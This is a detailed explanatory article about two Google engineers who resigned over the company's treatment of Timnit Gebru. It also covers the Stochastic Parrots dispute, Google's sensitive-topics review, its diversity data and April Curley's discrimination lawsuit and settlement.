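# The resignations of David Baker and Vinesh Kannan from Google over its treatment of Timnit Gebru

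## Timnit Gebru's exit from Google in December 2020

David Baker and Vinesh Kannan, two engineers at Google, quit in early 2021 and said publicly that they did so because of the company's treatment of a colleague, Timnit Gebru. KEYT's *Two Google employees quit over AI researcher Timnit Gebru's exit* reported that Baker was a director of engineering who had been at the company for more than 16 years. He worked on trust and safety, which involves protecting users from abuse, fraud and harmful content. Kannan was a software engineer. Gebru's dispute with Google had begun the previous autumn over a research paper.

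Gebru is a computer scientist who studies how AI systems come to treat groups of people differently. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini of MIT published evidence that commercial software for classifying faces by gender worked almost perfectly on white men and poorly on Black women. She also co-founded Black in AI, an organization for Black researchers. In September 2018 she joined Google to lead the Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, who had founded it in 2017. The team was part of Google's research division, had about a dozen members, and studied bias and other harms of AI.

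### The Stochastic Parrots paper

A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. By 2020 these models were commercially important. Google used its own model, BERT, in its search engine, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had drawn wide press coverage that summer. In September Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethical questions these systems raised. Bender had not, and the two decided to write a paper together. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) recounts that Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three other members of her team. The paper surveyed earlier research on the risks and included no new experiments.

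One of those risks is bias in the training text. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that a huge collection of web pages need not be representative. OpenAI gathered the text for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, by following links posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering can narrow the sample further. The builders of one large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly about sex, which also removes some text from online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people. A model trained on the remaining text learns its stereotypes, and no one can check a collection that is too big to document. Bender, Gebru and colleagues proposed collecting only as much text as a project has the budget to document.

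"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cited a 2019 estimate of energy use by Emma Strubell and colleagues. In an extreme case, training one language system, including an automated search for the best design, emitted about 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. A single training run of BERT used roughly as much energy as one flight across the United States. Bender and Gebru objected partly because people in the Maldives or Sudan bear the effects of climate change, while the models mostly serve English speakers.

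"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its argument that a language model learns only from the form of text and has no access to what the words are about. The model strings together sequences it has seen, according to how probably they combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Readers supply the meaning themselves, as they do with any fluent sentence, which makes the output easy to trust when it is wrong and easy to use for propaganda.

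Mitchell expected readers to find the paper boring, and an academic who saw the submitted version described it to Simonite as "middle of the road".

### From submission to 2 December

Gebru mentioned the paper in October to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, who replied that the subject was not his area but that he would learn from reading it. She also told the communications department about it. She sent the draft for internal review on 7 October and received approval the next day, according to Vice's *Google's Firing of an Ethics Researcher Shows the Limits*. She and her co-authors submitted it to a conference on fairness in computing, planned for March 2021.

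On Thursday 19 November a video meeting appeared in Gebru's calendar about two and a half hours before it was due to start. Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google's research division, told her to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names from it by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia then gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing the paper's supposed flaws and told him to read it to Gebru but not to send it. He read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. By Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, it proposed no specific edits. It criticised the paper for handling topics "casually" and being too bleak, and asserted that Google had designed all its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described.

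Gebru spent the rest of the holiday writing a six-page reply. She sent it the next day with a note saying she hoped for "further conversation rather than just further orders", and later read the note to MIT Technology Review. On Monday Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had either withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

The next day, 1 December, Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she offered Kacholia to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise, she would leave the company after taking time to make sure her team was stable. Gebru later wrote on Twitter that she had asked to settle "a last date" after her vacation.

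The second email went to Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list at Google Brain, her team's AI lab. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed it in full. Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because their leaders faced no consequences for ignoring them. She pointed out that only about 14% of the organization's hires that year were women. She described the order to retract the paper and called it "silencing marginalized voices". She also suggested looking for ways to pressure the company from outside, citing the Congressional Black Caucus as a body that had done so.

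On the evening of 2 December, while Gebru was in Austin, Texas, on a road trip, someone who reported to her wrote to ask whether she had resigned. Google had cut off her work account. She found a message from Kacholia in her personal inbox, rejecting her conditions and accepting her resignation. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," Kacholia wrote, because parts of Gebru's message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had fired her.

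### The two accounts

Dean gave Google's version in an email to staff the following morning, which Platformer printed below Gebru's. Both sides say that Google asked for the paper's withdrawal, and that Gebru answered with written conditions and said she would leave if Google did not meet them. Dean also agrees that the paper had internal approval before it went to the conference, but he objects that the approval came before the reviewers had given their feedback.

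Gebru and Google disagree about whether she resigned, and the word is at best a partial description of her departure. Dean wrote that Google would "accept and respect her decision to resign". Gebru says she never offered a resignation, and Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* reports that she calls what happened being "resignated". Platformer published two emails but not the one to Kacholia, which would settle the wording, although both sides describe it similarly. Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving, subject to a condition and on a date still to be agreed. Google chose the date, and Kacholia justified it by citing Gebru's conduct on the mailing list, which is a reason an employer gives for dismissing someone. Dean's email mentions her message to the list only as something he felt bad about, and his summary of it, that she had told hundreds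 of people to stop work on diversity programs, does not match her wording closely.

Dean said the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, when Google requires two weeks' notice. Several researchers told Bloomberg that the company did not enforce this rule evenly at the time, and the co-authors said they had shown the paper to others at Google and to outside experts. The one-day turnaround seems to be real, since Vice's dates also show it, but six weeks passed between the approval and Kacholia's order. Short notice explains why a fuller review came late, but not why the authors could not revise the paper once that review was done.

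Dean complained that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", in particular newer work on making large models more efficient and reducing their bias. The draft had 128 references. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, based on a copy of the draft, reported that the draft mentioned several efforts to cut the size and computing cost of models, and others to measure their bias, but judged them insufficient. That answers Dean better on efficiency than on bias, because measuring bias is different from reducing it. More awkwardly for Dean, Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher in Montreal, said reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive disclosures, "never for the quality of the literature review". The conference's reviewers later accepted the paper, which came out in March 2021 under four names, one of them the thinly disguised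 "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In the lecture slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) credited all seven people who had worked on the paper, including three from Gebru's team who are not named in the published version.

Google told Simonite that managers withheld their feedback partly because they feared Gebru would circulate it inside the company. Gebru thought that anonymous objections, read aloud with no chance to reply, had nothing to do with peer review.

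Nobody has established who decided to stop the paper, or why. Gebru and others think Google wanted to suppress criticism of a technology it planned to make money from, and one employee with experience of the review process told Simonite that resistance grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads". Others suspected a turf war with internal groups that also worked on responsible AI and had closer ties to the product teams. Some colleagues found Gebru confrontational, and she accepts that her outspokenness made her enemies. These explanations could all be true, and the published emails do not show which are.

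### The sensitive-topics review

Later in December, the Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin described a policy that made the suppression theory more plausible. Google's ordinary review of papers looked for problems such as leaked trade secrets. Earlier in 2020, in June according to three employees, Google had added a "sensitive topics" check, which asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they took up certain subjects. These included face analysis, sentiment analysis, and categorizing people by race, gender or political affiliation. Internal web pages listed dozens more, among them China, Israel, the oil industry, COVID-19, religion, self-driving vehicles, recommendation systems, and bias in Google's own services. The stated reason was that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

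Reuters found at least three cases in which Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light:

- Shortly before publication of a paper on recommendation systems, the kind YouTube uses to choose videos, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added that this did not mean hiding from real challenges. A draft had raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarization. In the final version the authors wrote that such systems can promote accurate information and fairness, and they removed every reference to Google products.
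- In a paper on understanding a foreign language, the authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after company reviewers asked them to.
- A third group had found that a language model can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers, the authors took out a discussion of how this might infringe copyright or break European privacy law.

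In the third case, the paper kept its findings but lost its legal analysis. The first is harder to defend, since the final text nearly reversed the draft's emphasis. Dave and Dastin also noted that some of these interventions came late, so it is not certain that each one went through the new procedure. They could not determine whether Gebru's paper had. Google declined to comment on their story. Mitchell, still at the company then (Google dismissed her in February 2021), told them that blocking publication on grounds out of line with good peer review amounted to "a serious problem of censorship". Dean had said earlier that month that Google was working to improve its reviews because too many checks "can become cumbersome".

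### The open letter and Pichai's memo

Google employees had by then been protesting for weeks. An open letter went up within a day of Gebru's announcement, calling her exit "unprecedented research censorship" and an act of retaliation. *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020) reports that the signatories wanted Dean and the others responsible to meet the Ethical AI team and explain how they had rejected the paper. They also wanted a public explanation and an "unequivocal commitment to research integrity and academic freedom". Nearly 600 Google employees had signed by the morning of 4 December. By 15 December, over 2,600 had signed, along with 4,300 people from universities, other companies and civil society. Google's parent company, Alphabet, employed about 135,000 people at the time, so roughly one in fifty signed.

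Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, wrote to all staff on 9 December. He said Gebru's departure had "seeded doubts and led some in our community to question their place at Google", apologized for that, and promised a review of what had happened. CBS News' *Google CEO Says Company Will Review Abrupt Exit Of AI Scholar* noted that he called the exit neither a firing nor a resignation, and wrote that the review would look at how Google could have "led a more respectful process". Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020) quoted tweets in which Gebru said the memo contained "no plans for accountability", and that Pichai was sorry for how things had played out but not for what the company had done to her. The review ended early in 2021 with an apology from Dean for how Google had handled the matter. Baker dated his resignation letter 5 January, before the review had ended.

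## Why David Baker and Vinesh Kannan resigned

Baker and Kannan left Google two weeks apart, though news reports presented their resignations together. Baker dated his resignation letter 5 January 2021, less than five weeks after Gebru's exit. He gave 19 January as his leaving date and posted the letter on LinkedIn. Kannan's last day was 2 February. He announced his departure on Twitter the next day, and Reuters then broke the news of both resignations. Other outlets were carrying the story by 4 February.

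### Baker's letter

Baker had joined Google by January 2005, when it had a few thousand employees. Google's *2021 Diversity Annual Report* (2021) says the company hired its first head of diversity in 2005 and set its first company-wide diversity goal in 2009, so he had been there for nearly all of its formal diversity effort. Baker wrote that the company he joined recognized that it had a diversity problem. It had since hired well over a hundred thousand people, he wrote, and "we remain a company with a diversity problem".

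The letter also went to an internal group for Black employees. The Plug's *As Google Attempts to Make Amends with HBCUs, Engineers Quit* quotes the letter, in which Baker wrote that "ultimately one issue", Gebru's departure, had ended his desire to work at Google.

The Next Web's *Google engineers quit after the company fired its star AI ethics researcher* has the fullest account of why Gebru's exit mattered so much to Baker, a director in another part of the company. He had tried to make Google's products trustworthy and its workforce more diverse, and he thought that losing Gebru undermined both efforts. She was a Black woman with a worldwide reputation for research on the ethics of computing, and she had been working on a paper critical of Google's technology. Trust and safety engineers deal mostly with people who misuse a product, while Gebru's team studied harm that the product causes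 by itself. Someone in Baker's job would have reason to want that work done well and inside the company.

Baker also wrote that Google could not claim to want a better-informed world "and then ignore how our products amplify biases". "Ignore" seems too strong, since Google had paid a team to study the subject since 2017. But Google had also put bias in its own services on the list of topics for the sensitive-topics review, and had just ordered the withdrawal of a paper that dealt partly with bias in language models. It would be fairer to say that Google funded research on the problem and then made some of the results harder to publish. Baker was also slightly wrong to describe the paper as one that Google "would not approve", because Google had approved it in October and changed its position six weeks later.

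Baker told CNN Business, in a report carried by KEYT, that he was exhausted from trying to improve the company's culture. This helps to explain why his letter, though about a single issue, can also be read as a complaint about his 16 years there. He said that someone as good as Gebru should be working at Google, "and Google failed to keep her employed, period".

This wording avoids the argument about whether Gebru resigned. Gebru clarified on Twitter that nobody at Google had explicitly told her she was fired. Baker's objection holds even if Google is right that she resigned, because the company still rejected her conditions and hurried her out.

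### Google's workforce figures

Google has published the make-up of its workforce since 2014, which makes it possible to check Baker's claim about diversity. Black employees made up 2.4% of its US staff in the first report and 3.7% in the 2020 report, the latest when he wrote. About 13% of the US population is Black. The 2020 share was lower in technical jobs (2.4%) and among leaders (2.6%), and Black women made up 1.6% of US staff. CNN gave the 3.7% as a share of all Google employees, but it covers only the United States. Google counts people of mixed race in every group they identify with, so its percentages are a little higher than they would be if it counted each person in only one group.

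The next report came out in July 2021, about six months after Baker left. According to a Reuters story in Arab News, the report's departure figures cover 2020, when both Gebru and Curley left. The figures are indexed so that 100 is the overall departure rate, which means a group at 121 leaves at a rate 21% above average.

| Google's annual report | Black share of US staff | Black share of US hires | Attrition index, Black staff | Attrition index, Black women |
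|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3.0% | 4.1% | 122 | 90 |
| 2019 | 3.3% | 4.8% | 112 | 92 |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 5.5% | 112 | 110 |
| 2021 | 4.4% | 8.8% | 121 | 146 |

Google calls representation a simple equation, "hiring minus attrition". The Black share of new US employees rose more that year than in the previous five combined, and in technical jobs it went from 3.5% to 6.2%. But retention of Black women got worse. Their attrition index rose by 36 points, the largest increase for any group that Google reports, though Native American women had a slightly higher index, at 148. For Black women in technical jobs, the index rose from 107 to 190. For Black men, it fell from 114 to 106.

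I would not lean too hard on that last number.

Black women were 1.8% of US staff and a smaller share of technical staff, so a modest number of departures can change their index substantially. The tables do not separate resignations from dismissals or give reasons for leaving. The figures also stop at the end of 2020, so they omit almost everyone who might have quit in reaction to Gebru's exit. These limitations do not explain the longer trend as easily. In the 2018 report, Black women left Google less often than the average employee, and their index rose in each of the next three reports.

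A year later, YPulse's *Google saw its largest growth of Black and Latinx employees* (2022) reported that the Black share of US staff had reached 5.3%. Google's chief diversity officer said that Black employees were leaving at about the company-wide rate for the first time, and that retention of Black women had improved. According to Google (2022), Black representation had grown twice as fast as the workforce overall.

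Baker was right that the problem had lasted, and it was getting worse for Black women while he was writing. He was less justified in accusing Google of ignoring "the conspicuous absence of many voices from within our walls". In 2020 the company hired Black employees at a higher rate than in any earlier year on record, and it had committed to doubling the number of Black US staff below leadership level by 2025. Baker could not have seen the new hiring figures in published form in January 2021.

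### Kannan's red line

Kannan had been at Google for only six months, according to The Plug, and worked on shopping features. *Kannan Helps Fellow Students Through Business Acumen*, a profile that his university, Illinois Tech, published around the time he graduated, describes how he and a classmate built a scheduling tool for student projects, turned it into a company, and sold it in 2017 to a firm that made software for teaching computer science. After graduating, he was to spend a summer at the Bureau of Labor Statistics and then join Google in Pittsburgh to work on machine learning.

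He was already thinking about what he might do if an employer's technology troubled him. He told the university that people who work in technology may lack the "personal and financial freedom to dig into systems that are unethical". He wanted to help solve the problem but did not yet know how.

When Kannan started at Google, he wrote down his red line, which KEYT quotes as "retaliation against a teammate who stands up for something I believe in". On 3 February he tweeted that the company had crossed it with Gebru and with April Curley, a Black recruiter who had announced in December that Google fired her for pressing it to hire qualified Black graduates. He must have used "teammate" to mean a colleague anywhere in the company. Curley lost her job in September 2020, so she and Kannan can have overlapped by only a month or two. He wrote that he had gained a lot from both women's work and that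 "they were wronged". He did not answer CNN's request for comment.

Setting a limit in advance has some advantages over deciding case by case. Someone who judges each incident as it comes can gradually get used to serious ones, because each is only a little worse than the last. Before he had settled into the job, Kannan chose an event that would make him leave. Once he believed it had happened, he did not need to weigh it against everything good about Google, and he could acknowledge in the same tweet that he had gained a lot there.

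The drawback is that the decision to resign then depends on whether the event fits the description. Retaliation is partly a matter of motive, and Kannan, a new engineer working on shopping features, was not well placed to judge the motives of managers in research or recruiting. In Gebru's case he had fairly good evidence, since Kacholia's email gave her message to the mailing list as a reason for ending her employment early. Google could reply that it objected to her conduct as a manager, not to the cause she was defending. The public had much less evidence in Curley's case, only her account and a brief denial from Google.

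Baker was judging where the company was heading, based on long experience, and Gebru's exit settled the question for him. His argument does not depend on a finding of retaliation. But one departure might be poor evidence about an employer of that size, and later events could show that he had misread the direction. The improved figures of 2022 are therefore some evidence against his view. They have no bearing on Kannan's argument, because hiring and keeping more Black employees in 2021 does not show whether Google retaliated against two women in 2020.

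### Google's response and the errors in the coverage

A Google spokeswoman declined to comment on either resignation. She pointed CNN to an earlier statement that the company did not "agree with the way April describes her termination" and thought it inappropriate to comment on April Curley's claims. On Gebru, Google referred to its earlier comments about restoring trust, which Pichai had promised to do in a December memo reported by Fortune (2020).

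Companies usually avoid discussing individual employees, for decent reasons. But Baker had also written about biased products and the make-up of the workforce, which are not personnel matters. Google could have answered him on hiring, where its record was improving, without saying anything about Gebru.

Some of the coverage got the two men wrong:

- The Plug wrote that both engineers had cited Gebru and Curley and had resigned that week. Only Kannan named Curley. Baker had been gone for two weeks, and the article itself quotes his line about a single issue.
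- Daws (2021) opened a report on the resignations by describing the departure of "high-profile AI experts". Baker worked on user safety. Kannan may have done some machine learning, but he was a recent graduate and nobody outside the company would have called him high-profile.
- The Next Web described Baker as the leader of the engineering team for trust and safety. CNN called him a director of engineering who worked on it, which could be a more junior position.

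David Baker never belonged to the Ethical AI team and is a different person from Dylan Baker, who resigned from that team a year later, on the same day as the sociologist Alex Hanna. *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (Hanna and Baker, 2022) contains the letters in which Hanna and Dylan Baker explained their decisions.

The first two errors matter because, if both men were AI experts, their resignations would look like a judgement by Gebru's peers on her research or on how Google reviewed it. Neither man claimed to be judging those things. Both objected to how Google treated people, and Baker also objected to what that meant for its products.

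### The open letter and the Alphabet Workers Union

Daws compared the two departures with those of at least a dozen employees who had resigned over a Pentagon contract to develop AI for military drones, which Google eventually dropped. The comparison is limited because the earlier resignations concerned a contract Google could give up, while neither Baker nor Kannan is known to have attached a demand to his resignation. Other protesters did make demands. The open letter asked for a public explanation, and Engadget reported that the Ethical AI team wanted Google to remove Kacholia and bring Gebru back in a higher position.

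Other employees were organizing for the longer term. On 4 January, the day before the date on Baker's letter, workers announced the Alphabet Workers Union, which is open to employees and contractors of Google's parent company. The union cited Gebru's exit as one of its reasons for forming, though it also grew out of several years of employee activism. The Verge's *Two Google engineers quit over firing of ethical AI leader Timnit Gebru* reported that the union had roughly 230 members when it was announced and more than 800 a month later.

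That is fast growth from a very small base. Eight hundred people were about 0.6% of Alphabet's 135,000 employees, and the real proportion was lower because contractors could join too. The open letter had 2,695 signatures from Google employees, more than three times the union's membership. Fewer people took the steps that demanded more of them, from signing a letter to paying union dues to giving up a job. Some employees may have left over Gebru without saying so, and more resigned publicly later, but in early February 2021 Baker and Kannan were the two whose reasons the press had reported.

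## April Curley's dismissal and her lawsuit against Google

April Curley sued Google a year after Kannan resigned. In the lawsuit, both sides gave far more detailed accounts than they had in her tweets and the company's short reply.

Google hired Curley in August 2014 to recruit students from historically Black colleges and universities. She had spent about three years doing similar work for Teach for America, a non-profit that recruits graduates to teach in poor areas, and had taught social studies at a Baltimore high school. By her own count, she helped bring more than 300 graduates into Google. The company dismissed her in September 2020, less than three months before Gebru's exit.

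In a Twitter thread that December, Curley accused Google of retaliation and wrote that a manager had disparaged her Baltimore accent. Google disputed her description of the dismissal.

Within weeks, HBCU 20x20, a job network for HBCU graduates, cancelled its partnership with Google, and in late January Pichai met the leaders of five HBCUs to discuss the company's relationship with their schools. KEYT reported that both events came after Curley and Gebru had spoken out, so Curley's tweets may not have been the only cause. But HBCU 20x20 had an obvious interest in her complaint, which was about how Google treated HBCU graduates who applied for jobs.

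### Levels, pay and interviews

Curley filed a class action in federal court in California on 18 March 2022, suing on behalf of herself and many others with similar claims. In the *Complaint* (2022), her lawyers Ben Crump, Suzanne Bish, Sam Sani and their colleagues accused Google of a nationwide pattern of discrimination against Black employees. Nayak (2022), in *Not 'Googly' enough*, highlighted the allegation that Google "pigeon-holed" these employees "into dead-end jobs".

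Much of the case concerns the level Google gives every job, which determines its salary range. Level 3 is typically for recent graduates. According to the *Complaint*, the target bonus is 15% of base salary at level 3 and 20% at level 4, where salaries are also higher, so someone who starts a level too low loses both salary and bonus every year. Curley alleged that Google placed Black hires at lower levels than their experience warranted, paid them less than colleagues at the same level, and steered them into roles with little chance of promotion.

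Curley cited her own case as an example. Google started her at level 3, although she argued that a master's degree and five years of work should have put her at level 5. In its formal answer to a later version of the lawsuit, Google (2024) admitted that her résumé listed this experience, that she began at level 3 and that she never rose above it. Google also described levels 2 and 3 as typically right for people with less experience in the position. That description fits Curley poorly, since she had already done much the same job for three years. She spent nearly two of the five years as a schoolteacher, which is a weaker argument for a higher level in recruiting.

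Her allegations about hiring are closer to what she had tweeted. She claimed that hiring managers rejected Black candidates for not being "googly" enough, a company word for fitting in. Her lawyers called the word "a plain dog whistle for race discrimination". She also alleged that interviewers "hazed" Black candidates by asking questions too hard for the level of the job to lower their scores. Google denied all of this.

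The claim about interview questions should be easier to test than the one about being "googly", because Google could compare the questions and scores of Black candidates with those of other applicants for the same jobs. The original *Complaint* contains no such comparison and names no rejected candidate, but two joined the case later. One of them, Ebony Thomas, applied for a recruiting job in 2021 at Google's invitation and had three interviews. Google answered that the interviewers disagreed about her, that its hiring committee therefore suggested a fourth interview, and that Google rejected her for legitimate reasons.

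Curley also described demeaning treatment by her managers. She alleged that some mixed up the three Black women on her team or called them "the girls", and that she was asked which colleagues she wanted to sleep with. She said human resources ignored her reports. Google admitted that she had raised concerns about two managers but said it had investigated each one thoroughly. It also said several of her supervisors were Black men. That complicates her account of racial bias by managers but has little bearing on retaliation, since a manager of any race can punish someone for complaining.

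### How Google came to dismiss her

The two sides agree on more of the sequence of events than their public statements suggested. The table compares the original *Complaint* with Google's answer.

| Date | Curley's account | Google's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Her manager put her up for a higher level. Google approved the raise, then told her it had no budget. | Her supervisor recommended a promotion, which Google did not accept. |
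| January 2020 | She filed a complaint with human resources, which did not investigate. | She asked human resources for advice about conflicts with her manager. |
| June 2020 | Google put her on an informal performance plan in retaliation for organizing colleagues. | Google put her on a "Step Up Plan". It denies retaliation. |
| August 2020 | Google told her to take severance or go on a formal 30-day plan, and she chose the plan. | She chose to go on a formal plan. |
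| September 2020 | Google fired her on the 11th, six days before the plan was due to end. | Google ended her employment that month. It denies retaliation. |

In the spring of 2020, about a dozen Black and Latino employees in Curley's department met several times to organize and drew up a list of reforms. The formal plan came two months after the informal one. Curley said that while she was on the formal plan, she told Google she was preparing a detailed report on racial bias in its hiring. She alleged that Google responded by ending the plan early and cutting off her access to the document.

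This timing is the best evidence for her claim. If managers had already decided that she would fail the plan, they had little to lose by waiting six more days. Google admitted the dismissal in its answer to the lawsuit but gave no reason for the date. Companies usually concede as little as they can in such answers, so its silence there is weaker evidence than it would be in an interview.

There is also some evidence against a simple link between the organizing and the performance plan. Curley herself said that Google had reprimanded her and cut her annual pay in late 2019, months before the group first met, so her managers were already unhappy with her. She attributed the reprimands to her speaking up in team meetings. She may well be right, but a manager could describe the same conduct as a problem with how she worked.

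### Google's defence in court

Five people joined Curley as plaintiffs in June 2022. Desiree Mayon, Ronika Lewis and Rayna Reid had worked at Google or still did, while Anim Aweh and Thomas had applied for jobs there without success. In October, Google (2022) asked the judge to throw out the class claims. Its lawyers argued that the plaintiffs were generalizing from their own experiences to thousands of people who worked in hundreds of jobs, in dozens of places, under thousands of managers. The proposed class included some of the managers whom the plaintiffs accused of discrimination.

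This objection is stronger against some claims than others. Whether Google fired Curley for her activism depends on what a handful of people knew and intended in the summer of 2020, and the answer would not help a program manager in another office. A company-wide system of levels, however, could disadvantage many people in the same way, and workforce data might reveal it.

Google also challenged Curley's claims under New York law, arguing that they were too old, had too little connection to New York, or lacked enough facts to support them. Curley said in her original *Complaint* that she had worked in New York City until her dismissal, but according to Google, she moved to its Washington office in December 2018. Google's motion did not challenge her individual retaliation claim under Section 1981, a federal law against racial discrimination in contracts, including those for employment.

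Law360's *Curley v. Google LLC* noted that, in July 2022, a civil rights firm representing Black employees objected to Google's proposed $22 million settlement of race and gender bias claims in New York, saying it would undermine the firm's own lawsuit. Google later argued that Curley had taken part in that settlement and so had given up her New York discrimination claims. Google did not list retaliation among those claims, so even on its view her retaliation claim was still pending in August 2024.

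### The $50 million settlement

The two sides exchanged workforce data and employee records, hired experts, and reached an agreement through a mediator in March 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Curley v. Google LLC* shows that the plaintiffs asked the court on 8 May to approve the agreement. Magistrate Judge Kandis Westmore gave preliminary approval that December. Ben Crump Law (2026) announced final approval on 7 May 2026, the day of the hearing, and the written order followed a week later.

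The Star's *Google settles racial discrimination lawsuit for US$50mil* reported that the suit had "received class action status". It had that status only for the purposes of the settlement. Google never accepted that the case could go to trial as a class action, and the court never ruled on whether it could.

The settlement class is much smaller than the nationwide one Curley first proposed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Class Action, Proposed Settlement Agreement, and Final Approval Hearing* defines it as people whom Google's records identify as Black, including those of mixed race, and who held jobs at levels 3 to 6:

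- in California at any time from 18 March 2018 to 31 December 2023, or
- in New York at any time from 15 October 2017 to 31 December 2023.

It leaves out people who held only legal jobs and anyone who signed a general release of claims between the start of the period for their state and 7 December 2025. It also leaves out Reid, who had worked in Texas, and rejected applicants such as Aweh and Thomas.

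Courthouse News' *Black Google workers one step closer to $50 million settlement* (2025) put the class at more than 4,000 people. An equal split of $50 million would give each person at most $12,500. The lawyers could ask for up to a quarter of the fund, and the three class representatives, Curley, Mayon and Lewis, could each ask for up to $50,000 on top of their own claims. If the court granted those maximum amounts, about $9,300 per person would remain before litigation expenses, administration and payroll taxes.

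Many class settlements use a formula to set payments, but here each person has to file a claim with evidence of discrimination or retaliation, financial loss and emotional distress. Lynn Cohn, a law professor at Northwestern University, oversees the assessment of claims, and class members cannot appeal the result. Someone with a well-documented case could receive far more than the $12,500 average. Class members who don't file a claim receive no payment, and they still lose the right to sue unless they opted out by 20 March 2026.

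Google also agreed to several duties, which Courthouse News reported would last three years. It must check for unexplained racial differences in pay before it finalizes salaries each year, and correct any it finds. It must investigate employees' concerns about pay, job levels and performance reviews, and keep its rules for assigning levels fair. It must also tell applicants and employees the salary range for a job, and must not ask applicants what they earned before.

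These duties probably changed less than the list suggests, because the court described Google as having to "continue its practice" of analysing pay by race and of not asking about past salaries. The settlement has some value in making those practices harder to drop. Google also agreed not to force employment disputes into private arbitration, where employees give up the right to go to court. That commitment lasted only through August 2026, less than four months after final approval.

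### The end of Curley's retaliation claim

Curley's retaliation claim ended in the settlement, without a trial. She belonged to the class because she had worked in New York until late 2018, but class members gave up claims from their work elsewhere as well as in New York and California. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed dismissal and retaliation among the race-based claims that the settlement would end, including those under Section 1981. That covers her firing in 2020, even though Google said she was working in Washington by then. The court did not rule on whether Google had retaliated against her, and Google admitted no liability. When the parties announced the deal, Google said it "strongly disagrees" with the allegation that it had treated anyone improperly.

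Curley could still file an individual claim describing the retaliation. Even a large award would not be a finding against Google, because the company does not see the claim forms and so cannot dispute them.

The settlement therefore neither confirms nor refutes Kannan's statement that Curley was "wronged". The $50 million payment is weak evidence because Google might have paid it to avoid a trial whether or not it expected to lose. Google's services brought in more than $168 billion in 2020, or about $50 million every two and a half hours. The money also settled the claims of thousands of people, many of whom had no dispute with Google over a dismissal.

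The agreed dates are more useful for judging Kannan's statement, although he probably did not have all of them when he resigned. They make retaliation plausible, but to decide whether it happened, a jury would have needed to see the two performance plans and anything Curley's managers wrote about why they ended the second one early.

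## What happened to Google's Ethical AI team

April Curley sued Google. The Ethical AI team had been taking its complaints to Google's managers for two years before Gebru left.

### Disputes before December 2020

Margaret Mitchell came to Google from Microsoft in 2016 and began looking for ways to build products that do not harm some groups of people more than others. The team started in 2017, when two colleagues with the same interest asked her to become their manager. "This team wasn't started because Google was feeling particularly magnanimous," Alex Hanna, a sociologist on the team, told Bloomberg. Hanna credited Mitchell, who had pushed for it.

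In April 2021 Bloomberg described the team's earlier conflicts, drawing on accounts from more than a dozen current and former employees and outside researchers. In the fall of 2018, soon after Gebru arrived, she and another researcher, Katherine Heller, told their bosses that people at another institution had accused a man in Jeff Dean's AI group of sexual harassment. Gebru and Mitchell then raised the case with Dean over lunch. They also complained that women got lower job titles than less qualified men, and that colleagues left Mitchell out of meetings and emails. Dean said he had not heard the harassment claims and would look into them, but he disputed that Google systematically gave women titles that were too low. Soon afterwards he put the accused man in charge of a significant new research project. He dismissed the man in July 2019 for "leadership issues". Google told Bloomberg that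 it had started investigating as soon as it received the reports, and that many of the accounts were inaccurate.

In spring 2020 Gebru wanted to study data released by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, to find out whether its system detects pedestrians equally well across skin tones. Google's lawyers asked the team to speak to Waymo first. Waymo employees then questioned the researchers for months about why skin color interested them and what they would do with the results. Waymo said it wanted any conclusions to be "reliable, meaningful and accurate". The study went ahead after Gebru had left, but Waymo kept the power to decide whether the researchers could publish it.

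Still, Google gave Gebru a diversity award in 2019, and Dean helped her get a promotion in spring 2020. By her account, his one suggestion was that she help colleagues developing large language models follow the company's AI principles. She took his advice, and language models became the subject of the Stochastic Parrots paper. This support is hard to reconcile with the idea that Dean had wanted her out since 2018. But the earlier disputes help explain why her team did not see her exit as an isolated mistake.

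### The team's demands

At first the team thought Google might change its mind. Members met any leader who would listen, and Mitchell even wrote an apology for Dean to use. On 16 December 2020, two weeks after Gebru's exit, Hanna sent a letter to Pichai and other executives on the team's behalf. Eidelson and Bergen (2020), in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*, reported what the team wanted:

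- an offer to Gebru to come back "at a higher level"
- apologies to her from Dean and Megan Kacholia, the vice president who had ordered her to retract the paper
- Kacholia's removal from the team's reporting line
- a public commitment to academic integrity
- racial literacy training for managers

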